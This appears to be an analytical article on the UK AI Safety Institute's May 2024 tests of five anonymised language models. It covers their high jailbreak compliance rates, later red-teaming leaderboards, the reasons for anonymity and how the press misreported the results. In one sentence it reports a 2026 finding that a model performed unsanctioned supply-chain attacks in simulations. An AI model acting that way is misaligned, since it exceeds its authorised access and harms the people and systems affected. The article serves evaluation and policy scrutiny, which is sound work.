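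The rise from minutes to hours is based on only two systems, which AISI did not name. If they came from different companies, the difference may partly reflect how much each spent on defence, as well as progress over six months. AISI found large differences even among systems released at about the same time, and some could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

Protection also varied by subject. In AISI's *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), bypassing safeguards took about five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards themselves and the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies people already have.

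More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI found that scores on a difficult science benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Mazeika and colleagues had found in 2024 that larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones from the same family. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to effort and investment, and adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress.

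AISI took the comparison between capability and resistance from a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous models to carry out 44 harmful actions, and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. This rate is far below those in AISI's May 2024 chart, but it includes all failed attempts, whereas AISI reported only attacks it had already tuned. A model can resist the great majority of attempts and still be highly vulnerable to the few people who find a method that works.

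The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that developers were combining several layers of protection and that attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads were succeeding less often. But skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

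In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison that AISI's 2024 test design could not have provided. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried. It found no universal jailbreak for those two models costing less than an estimated $14,000, but the tests do not show what an attacker with more money or a better method could do.

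## Why the models were not named, and what can be inferred about them

AISI introduced the five colours with a note in brackets, "models are anonymised", and did not explain why. According to Computer Weekly, it declined to say publicly which companies' models it had tested. Holyrood's *AI chatbots highly vulnerable to dangerous prompts, UK government finds* and TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* also noted that the government was withholding the names.

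AISI gave each developer more detailed findings about its own model than it released to the public, so that the developer could assess and improve the model's safety. Each company could presumably work out which colour stood for its model.

### No stated reason

In its February 2024 approach to evaluations, AISI said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Viscount Camrose, a minister in the department, listed the same restrictions in a written answer to the House of Lords on 9 May 2024, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

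Both statements came before the May post, and neither mentions withholding a model's name. Two of the three restrictions fit the case badly, because the name of a product already on the market is not proprietary, and it is hard to see how the name alone could endanger national security. A name next to a poor score could count as "sensitive", but that word is vague enough to cover almost anything a company would dislike.

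AISI said in February that it kept the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone manipulating the tests. That is a good reason to keep the questions private, but naming the models would not have revealed any questions.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, came closest to giving a reason in January 2026, when an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the full answer, and its *Grok* (2026) shows he used the same wording in March about xAI's model. But Narayan was speaking more than a year and a half after the May post, for a different government, and he was not asked about the five models.

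In its October 2024 account of lessons learned, AISI described giving a code name to each main AI company and to each test of an unreleased model, so that people outside the testing team would not learn about commercially sensitive work. The colour labels in the May results may have come from the same practice, though AISI did not make that connection.

None of these statements explains why AISI anonymised the five models. Its motives can therefore only be inferred from its situation in spring 2024, when it needed something from the companies whose models it was testing.

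### The dispute over unreleased models

AISI needed access to models before their release. On 17 April 2024, in the same month as the tests, Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether the institute had received the models that developers were about to launch. He also asked whether developers had made changes at the institute's request. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement, but she would not go into specifics.

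Two days later, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to their unreleased models. These three companies had not necessarily refused, since they might still have been negotiating terms or have had no model ready.

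It is also unclear which companies had promised access. The committee lists the developers that agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing before deployment: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes a firmer commitment, to give AISI early access to the latest models, to only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. An agreement to work with governments on testing does not clearly oblige a company to hand over every model before launch, so a developer could have withheld one without believing it had broken its word.

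The committee published its report on 28 May, eight days after AISI's results. It said the access problems were a major concern "if accurate". It asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before deployment, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also asked for a list of the models AISI had been unable to obtain, the name of any developer that had refused access, and that developer's justification. In the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark repeated the call to name such companies.

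The committee did not ask for the names of the five models, although it mentioned the May results in the same chapter and called tests of available models "clearly a worthwhile undertaking". A list of companies that refused early access would not have revealed which models AISI had tested in April. AISI could test a public model without the company's help, so a company that refused all early access could still have had a model among the five. The model with the worst score could also have come from a company that gave AISI everything it asked for.

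The committee published the government's reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), on 10 January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, ministers promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, and more than a year after Bletchley, work was still under way on access agreements for testing models before and after release.

Even Google DeepMind, which had reportedly cooperated in 2024, later faced criticism. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, contrary to commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI. But TIME established that it had not done so before release, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI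 safety pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Why AISI may have preferred anonymity

The access dispute suggests a motive for withholding the names. AISI could not compel companies to hand over unreleased models, and a company whose model had just come last in a government chart might have been slower to cooperate. The models in the April tests were already public, so AISI didn't need the companies' goodwill until the next tests. By October it was asking for three things that no outsider can get from a product on general sale: versions of models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the companies' own testers.

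Protecting AISI's access to models is the best argument for anonymity, and the models being public does little to weaken it. But if AISI withheld names for this reason, it gave companies that had not granted access the same protection as those that had. Naming public models might have encouraged cooperation, because a developer that expected AISI to test its model and publish the result anyway would have had more reason to let the institute in early, while there was still time to fix problems. Whether naming models in May 2024 would have done more to encourage cooperation or to discourage it is a matter of judgement, and a new institute with no legal powers had reason to be cautious.

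AISI may also have worried that readers would treat results from a single point in time as a ranking. The models had not all taken the same tests, and their scores under jailbreak attacks could not support a ranking, but journalists would probably have ranked named companies anyway. A company with good results could also have advertised them as a government endorsement, which AISI would not have wanted because it insisted that it did not certify models as safe.

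The risk of a false ranking was the same whether or not the models were public. Using colours as names only partly prevented such a ranking, since AISI itself reported that Purple had beaten the experts on some questions and that Yellow had given more incomplete answers than the rest. Anonymity did prevent the ranking from helping or hurting a company. AISI could instead have named the models and published their full scores and the number of questions. This would have let readers judge how much the differences meant, but it would have relied on them to look at the details.

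A third possible worry is that names would have directed attackers to the weakest model. The models' public availability increases this risk, because an attacker could have used the information the same day. But the names would have helped attackers little, because AISI did not publish its own attacks, which had produced compliance rates near 100%. Without those attacks, a malicious user would mainly have learned that Green was the most likely to answer the private harmful questions when simply asked, which anyone could have discovered by putting a few dozen similar questions to each public model.

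Academic researchers were already publishing jailbreak results for named models, as Mazeika and colleagues did in HarmBench in February 2024. In computer security, researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a weakness first, allow time for a repair and then publish. AISI did tell the developers first, which could have justified withholding the names for some months, but not permanently.

Finally, AISI may have promised the companies confidentiality. Such terms are common in testing before release. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes some of them. In one arrangement, outside testers need approval to publish work they did before release under a confidentiality agreement. In another, they may publish without approval once the model is out, if they independently tested the released version.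 AISI's April tests look much more like the second. But these terms date from a year and a half later and mostly concern private testers, so they are only a rough guide to what AISI agreed in 2024, if it agreed anything.

### What readers lost

Because AISI did not name the five models, the people using them could not act on the results. A school or business choosing a chatbot in May 2024 might have wanted to know which model answered more than a quarter of AISI's private harmful questions without any jailbreak. This objection is stronger because the models were public. If AISI had tested unreleased prototypes, nobody outside the companies would have been deciding whether to use them.

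The main practical loss from withholding the names was that readers could not compare how specific models behaved without an attack, though that comparison might have gone out of date when a developer updated its model. The names would have mattered less for some other decisions. All four models in the jailbreak results were vulnerable to AISI's attacks, so someone worried about determined attackers would have reached the same conclusion about each of them. The science scores would have been of little use to ordinary buyers, who rarely choose a model for its knowledge of advanced biology.

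Withholding the names hurt researchers more. In its October 2024 account, AISI's first argument for outside testing was that it provides an independent check on companies' claims about their models. But when a developer publishes its own refusal rates, only AISI and the developer can compare them with an anonymous AISI result. If AISI had named the models, outsiders could have made that comparison and also run the public hacking puzzles and HarmBench questions on the same models. A large disagreement with AISI's results would have been worth investigating.

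Because the models were unnamed, no company had to answer publicly for a poor score. Neither reporters nor a parliamentary committee could ask Green's developer why its model complied so often. The developer had AISI's detailed findings and may have acted on them, but the public had no way to check. In October AISI said, as an example of the good that outside testing can do, that a developer might strengthen its safeguards after learning where its model complied with harmful requests. If Green's developer did that, the May post could not show it, and AISI could not point to the improvement without revealing the name.

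AISI could have listed the five models without saying which was which, or named them after a few months. A list would have protected individual science scores fairly well, but it would have done much less to protect the jailbreak results, because all four models in that test were highly vulnerable. Readers would have known that at least four of the five listed products had failed, though not which one was Yellow, the model left out of the test. AISI may have seen little difference between publishing such a list and identifying each model.

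### Narrowing down the five

According to the post, the models were large language models from "major labs" that were already in public use, and AISI tested them in April 2024. That rules out GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May, and every later model. AISI said in its February policy that it chose models to test by estimating the risk that they had harmful abilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they were likely to be. A small or obscure model is therefore unlikely to have been among the five.

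AISI mentioned the programming interface only when describing its jailbreaks, so this clue applies to Red, Purple, Blue and Green, but not necessarily to Yellow. It also does not rule out models that anyone can download, because hosting companies offer many of these through an interface too. AISI had said in February that it would consider openly released systems as well as restricted ones.

The number of developers is uncertain. AISI wrote that it had shared findings "for their model with each developer", and the singular "model" might mean that each company had one model in the test, but a single word is weak evidence. AISI did not define "major labs", and one lab could have several suitable models. Anthropic, for example, was selling three sizes of Claude 3 in April 2024. Tech.eu noted that it was also unknown whether AISI had tested the latest versions, so even the correct product name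 might not identify the exact model.

If ten models fitted the clues, there would be 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways to match five of them to the colours. Someone who knew which five AISI had tested would still have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possibilities. If that person also knew which two models were the weakest on AISI's science questions, those two would be Green and Yellow in some order. The other three would be Red, Purple and Blue in some order, leaving 2 × 6 = 12 possibilities.

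The scores do not give a simple ranking of the models by ability. Red did better than Green on the science questions, yet AISI reported software results for Green and none for Red. AISI must have chosen models for the software tasks by some criterion other than general ability, or Red must have been weaker than Green in ways that its science results did not reveal.

An outsider could have tried to identify the models in May 2024 by running the 83 high-school hacking puzzles on every plausible candidate and comparing the scores with AISI's chart. This would be the most direct method, but chance alone could produce a false match. Suppose that a model reliably solves or fails 63 of the puzzles and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20 within its three attempts. The number of puzzles it solves will vary from one run of the test to the next, and the difference between two runs has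 a standard deviation of

√(2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 puzzles

or about 4 percentage points. A candidate that came within 4 points of a coloured bar would be a reasonable match, and so would any rival of similar ability. A different scaffold could shift the scores further. Agreement across several tests would be stronger evidence, but developers withdraw old models, which makes such an exercise harder with every year that passes.

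Published scores for named models are even less useful for identifying the tested models. METR later estimated time horizons for several models that were public in April 2024, and the estimates are so close together that any of those models might have matched Purple's and Blue's results on the short software tasks.

Information about AISI's wider testing does not identify the five either. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported in November that officials had confirmed testing an OpenAI model and said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward. A later ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* put the total at more than 30 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The May test may not have included all three companies, because AISI tested at least 11 other models in its first year and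 the officials could have been referring to those. The access dispute does not help identify the five, since AISI did not need early access to test a public model.

### Named results from late 2024 onward

By late 2024, AISI had begun to name the models it tested, publishing reports on its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Commercial sensitivity should be greatest before a launch, so these reports are evidence that AISI could name models and still work with their developers. They do not prove that it could have done so in May 2024, when it had much less of a record to show the companies.

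By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was also naming models when it reported unwelcome findings. On 28 September it published a post headlined "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". According to the summary, the model did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the institute withheld the names in May 2024 for fear of offending companies, it had evidently become less afraid by 2026, or had agreed terms that allowed it to publish such findings.

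AISI still withheld some models' names after it began publishing named results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 did not name the two systems in its jailbreak comparison. Narayan's refusals to discuss which models AISI was testing came in the first months of 2026, more than a year after the first named results. This practice would make sense if AISI named a model only after the developer had agreed or the model's involvement was already public, while ministers kept quiet about everything else. That is again an inference, since Narayan said only that the institute aimed to publish results "where possible", given the sensitivities.

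When AISI updated the May 2024 post in 2025, it still identified the five models only by colour. By then, newer models had overtaken all five, and the older models' weaknesses were of little use to an attacker or a competitor. AISI may have withheld the names because it had promised confidentiality or did not want to reopen an old result. The names would still be useful to researchers, who could compare the April 2024 scores with everything else they know about those models.

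## How journalists and researchers read the results

AISI put the jailbreaks last among its four headline findings. Most news reports put them first. Infosecurity Magazine, Engadget, Holyrood, TechRadar and iStart all led with the weak safeguards, as did Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, and the security company Bitdefender on its blog. Eight of the reports compare as follows:

| Outlet | Led with | Other results it gave | Models it counted in the jailbreak test |
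|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | The San Francisco office | Science, hacking, software | Five |
| Tech.eu | The release of the results | Science, hacking, software | No separate number |
| Holyrood | Jailbreaks | Science, hacking, software | Five |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Jailbreaks | Hacking, software | Four |
| Engadget | Jailbreaks | None | Four |
| TechRadar | Jailbreaks | None | Five |
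| Cybersecurity Dive | Jailbreaks | None | Five |
| Bitdefender | Jailbreaks | None | Four |

It made sense to lead with the jailbreak results because the compliance rates were so high that a small sample or a few grading mistakes could hardly have changed the conclusion. Those problems could more easily have changed the conclusions about hacking and software.

A jailbroken model's knowledge and skills limit the harm it can do, and AISI's other three tests were meant to measure both. Engadget and TechRadar reported that the safeguards failed, but they left out that several models had matched PhD-level scientists on AISI's questions, which makes the failure more worrying, and that none had finished a long software task, which makes it less worrying.

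### Miscounted models and a misidentified report

Engadget wrote that AISI had tested four models. AISI tested five, but its jailbreak results, the only part Engadget covered, were for four. Bitdefender also counted four and wrote that AISI had asked them chemistry and biology questions, but AISI asked all five models those questions.

TechRadar and Cybersecurity Dive made the opposite mistake and reported that the safeguards of all five models had failed. This mistake was easy to make because AISI's headline was ambiguous. It is the more serious of the two because it attributes a failure to Yellow.

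TechRadar also seems to have confused AISI's post with another publication. It called the results an interim report, to be followed later in the year by a full one with research from more than 30 countries. That description fits the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. AISI listed the test results and that report separately in its progress report. *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024), a summary for the trade body techUK, also listed them separately, but described the test results only as "revealing vulnerabilities".

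The results came from AISI alone, though the confusion makes them look like the work of an international panel. Outside experts had not yet started reviewing AISI's publications. The institute wrote that it was still setting up an external peer-review panel, to add to the reviews by its own research directors and government experts.

### Rates and findings without their conditions

Engadget reported that under attack the models answered 98% to 100% of the harmful questions. It left out that this rate is based on the most compliant of five answers to each question, and that the rates for first answers were lower. Infosecurity Magazine mentioned the five attempts, but wrote that the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% "of cases". A reader could take this to mean that at least nine in ten answers were harmful, but a question counted if just one of its five answers was.

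TechRadar's headline said readers could beat the guardrails "even if you don't mean to", and iStart made the same claim. Both were apparently paraphrasing AISI's finding that some models gave harmful outputs "even without dedicated attempts to circumvent their safeguards". But in that part of the test AISI asked explicitly harmful questions in plain words, so it found that people deliberately seeking harmful answers sometimes needed no trick to get them. AISI did not test whether innocent questions could lead to harmful answers.

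Bitdefender wrote that the tests were not designed to determine whether the answers were correct. This is partly right, because AISI checked correctness only on harmless questions.

Engadget reported that every model answered at least a few harmful questions without a jailbreak, while AISI had written in its summary that "some" models did. The chart appears to support Engadget, since the lowest rate Data Phoenix read from it for the private questions was 8%.

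Tech.eu wrote that the results did not cover short-term risks such as bias or misinformation. This was right about bias, but HarmBench, the public question set that AISI used, includes misinformation. According to Holyrood, the prompts included requests for an article suggesting that the Holocaust did not happen and for text to persuade someone to commit suicide. The tests therefore covered whether a model would write misinformation on request, but not how often it misleads people who ask in good faith.

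### Were the models useful to attackers?

Infosecurity Magazine concluded from the hacking and software results that language models were "likely not significantly helpful tools for cyber-attackers". AISI made no claim this strong in its post, and the tests cannot support it.

AISI had said that a model could contribute to an attack by explaining to a person how to exploit a weakness or by attacking a system itself. The models worked alone on the puzzles and software tasks, so the results are mainly relevant to attacks a model carries out by itself and give little evidence of how much it would help a human attacker.

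The magazine's own article also gave a reason for doubt, since its first half reported that the models complied with nearly all harmful questions under attack. The public questions included requests for help with cybercrime. Answers to those requests are at least as relevant to a criminal as the solution to a puzzle for high-school students, though nobody outside AISI can say how useful the answers were.

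The conclusion may still have been roughly true in spring 2024. AISI found in February that a public model might help a novice with a limited number of hacking tasks. That finding is better evidence than the puzzle scores, but Infosecurity Magazine did not cite it.

Computer Weekly slightly overstated the models' abilities when it reported that they could complete "basic to intermediary" security challenges, since AISI called the puzzles they solved simple. The article described the long software tasks more carefully than AISI's own headline did, because it mentioned that the models made good initial plans.

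### What the quoted companies were talking about

Some journalists compared the results with companies' promises. Holyrood cited OpenAI's statement from the year before that it did not allow anyone to use its technology "to generate hateful, harassing, violent or adult content". It also reported that Meta had tested its Llama 2 model for problematic responses, and that Google had built filters against toxic language and hate speech into Gemini.

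These were general statements about safety, not replies to AISI. OpenAI's statement is a rule for users, and doesn't show how reliably a model refuses someone who breaks it. Meta's statement was about a model it had already replaced with Llama 3 in April 2024, the month of the tests. Google's filters might have been part of what AISI tested, or part of a product that AISI did not use.

The companies' statements don't show which models AISI tested either. A journalist writing about chatbot safety would look up what the best-known companies had promised, whether or not their models were among the five. TechRadar contrasted the results with claims by "all of the leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Meta and Google", so a reader could easily conclude that those three companies had failed the test.

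Cybersecurity Dive avoided this by writing about the industry as a whole. It mentioned the voluntary testing commitments that about a dozen developers had made to the White House, and safety features that Amazon and Microsoft had added to their services for business customers. The jailbreak results could not show how well those features worked, because they are separate from a model's own training. But the article's advice that companies using AI should not rely on vendors' safeguards alone does follow from the results.

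Neither these articles nor the reports in Computer Weekly, Engadget, Infosecurity Magazine and Tech.eu quote a company responding to the tests. A developer had little reason to comment publicly, since defending its model would have confirmed that it was one of the five.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its critique of AISI on 17 May 2024, three days before the results came out. Computer Weekly described the critique alongside the results, under the heading "Limits of AISI testing". The magazine gave the critique's date, but a hurried reader might have taken it for a verdict on the five models. The Ada Lovelace Institute based the critique on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations in industry, academia and civil society, and most of its points can be checked against what AISI published.

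One objection was that developers can game tests by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use. The May results were fairly well protected against this because AISI chose the tests and the science questions were private. HarmBench was public, so a developer could have trained a model to refuse its questions and made it look safer than it was, but all four models did badly on it. The institute added that existing tests favour some risks over others and are especially poor at capturing effects on minority communities. None of the May tests looked at such effects, so this criticism does apply to them.

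The critique also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company gives evaluators one version of a model and sells another. AISI reduced this risk by testing models already in public use, but could not remove it, because a developer can change a model at any time and small changes can override safety features. Infosecurity Magazine and Holyrood referred to chatbots in their headlines, which blurred the difference between a model and a finished product.

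The institute's most basic objection was that a model's safety depends on how it is used. A regulator testing a drug or an aircraft engine knows fairly well how people will use it, but a language model might end up in a homework helper or a bank's customer service, with different dangers in each. In AISI's science tests, a high score means that a model can help a vaccine researcher and also, perhaps, someone trying to make a weapon.

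Beyond the dispute over unreleased models, the critique said that even evaluators with access to a model can usually only send it prompts and cannot see its training data. With that data, AISI could have searched directly for solutions to the public hacking puzzles instead of relying on ten private puzzles to detect memorisation.

Finally, the institute reported that many evaluators said current tests suit companies better than the public, because companies care most about performance and risks to their reputation. HarmBench gives this some support, since it is based on AI companies' own usage policies. AISI's private questions, however, covered dangers that it had chosen itself.

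### Tests without the power to block a release

AISI accepted much of the argument about real-world use. It wrote in the May post that it was "acutely aware" of a possible gap between how a model performs in tests and in use, and that people might use models in harmful ways its tests had not anticipated. It also said it had begun research on how advanced AI directly affects its users. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that AISI was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. AISI said its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". They therefore agreed about what the tests could show, but disagreed about whether a government institute should be content with that.

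According to the critique, testing is "only meaningful" if the law also allows a regulator to keep a product off the market. The May results make a good case for such a power. AISI found that four public models were highly vulnerable, but it could only send its findings to the developers and hope they acted.

Still, "only meaningful" is too strong, because a developer can use a test result to fix a model without being forced to, and ministers can use it to decide what the law should require. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister in AISI's department, had told Tech.eu the week before that legislation would come "eventually" and that testing would inform it.

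The institute's arguments are also in some tension. If tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the products built on it, they are a weak basis for banning the model. The institute's answer was to change both the tests and the law. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test products in the settings where people use them, perhaps starting with systems the government was itself trying out. It also called for powers to demand training data and to remove unsafe products from sale.

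This would be expensive. The institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. AISI had about £100 million to last until 2030, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 policy paper by Araujo, Fort and Guest on the British, American and Japanese institutes.

Araujo and colleagues were more favourable to the voluntary model than the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had headed part of its critique "Testing without teeth". They argued that an institute without regulatory powers can stay small and expert, and avoids political fights. They also credited the institutes with "adding teeth" to the demand for access, and argued that being part of government probably helped them negotiate it, because companies that refused would risk stricter rules.

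The reported refusals of spring 2024 support the Ada Lovelace Institute's view, while AISI's later pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 support the view of Araujo and colleagues. Those tests show that companies would give AISI access without being compelled to. But access is only part of the disagreement, and the tests do not show whether a company would delay a launch because AISI asked it to.

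The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in July 2024 with a longer report, *Under the radar?*. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, its main finding was that evaluations can be useful but cannot by themselves establish that a product is safe.

### Later use by researchers

Araujo and colleagues used the May post as evidence of what AISI was doing. Their table of the institutes' work quoted the four questions AISI had set out to answer, such as whether models could help with cyber-attacks, but left out AISI's findings and caveats. Based on the post, they judged that AISI was the only one of the three institutes to have published significant work on concrete evaluations.

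Their general description of evaluations fits the May tests less well. They considered evaluations promising because a pass or a fail should lead to actions decided in advance. AISI did not say in the post what biology score would be too high or what compliance rate would be unacceptable, so no action could follow automatically from the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, cites a newer report by the institute, on o1, from December 2024. It also cites a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini on the effects of publicly naming companies whose AI products had given biased results. Outsiders cannot do such a study of the May results because the institute did not name the models.

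*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) relies on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead. It presents AISI as a revealing case of human evaluators facing systems that may be more capable than they are. As evidence, it says that frontier models can complete security tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years of experience, but AISI had reported this of only one model. Some journalists overgeneralized in a similar way in 2024, when they applied jailbreak results for four models to all five.

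The paper also infers that the models' abilities exceed the evaluators' expertise. AISI compared the models with experts who answered the same questions or did the same tasks, but checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A program can confirm that a model has found the flag in a hacking puzzle even if nobody at AISI could have solved the puzzle. The inference is more convincing for open-ended work, such as planning a new experiment, where judging the result takes nearly as much expertise as doing the work.
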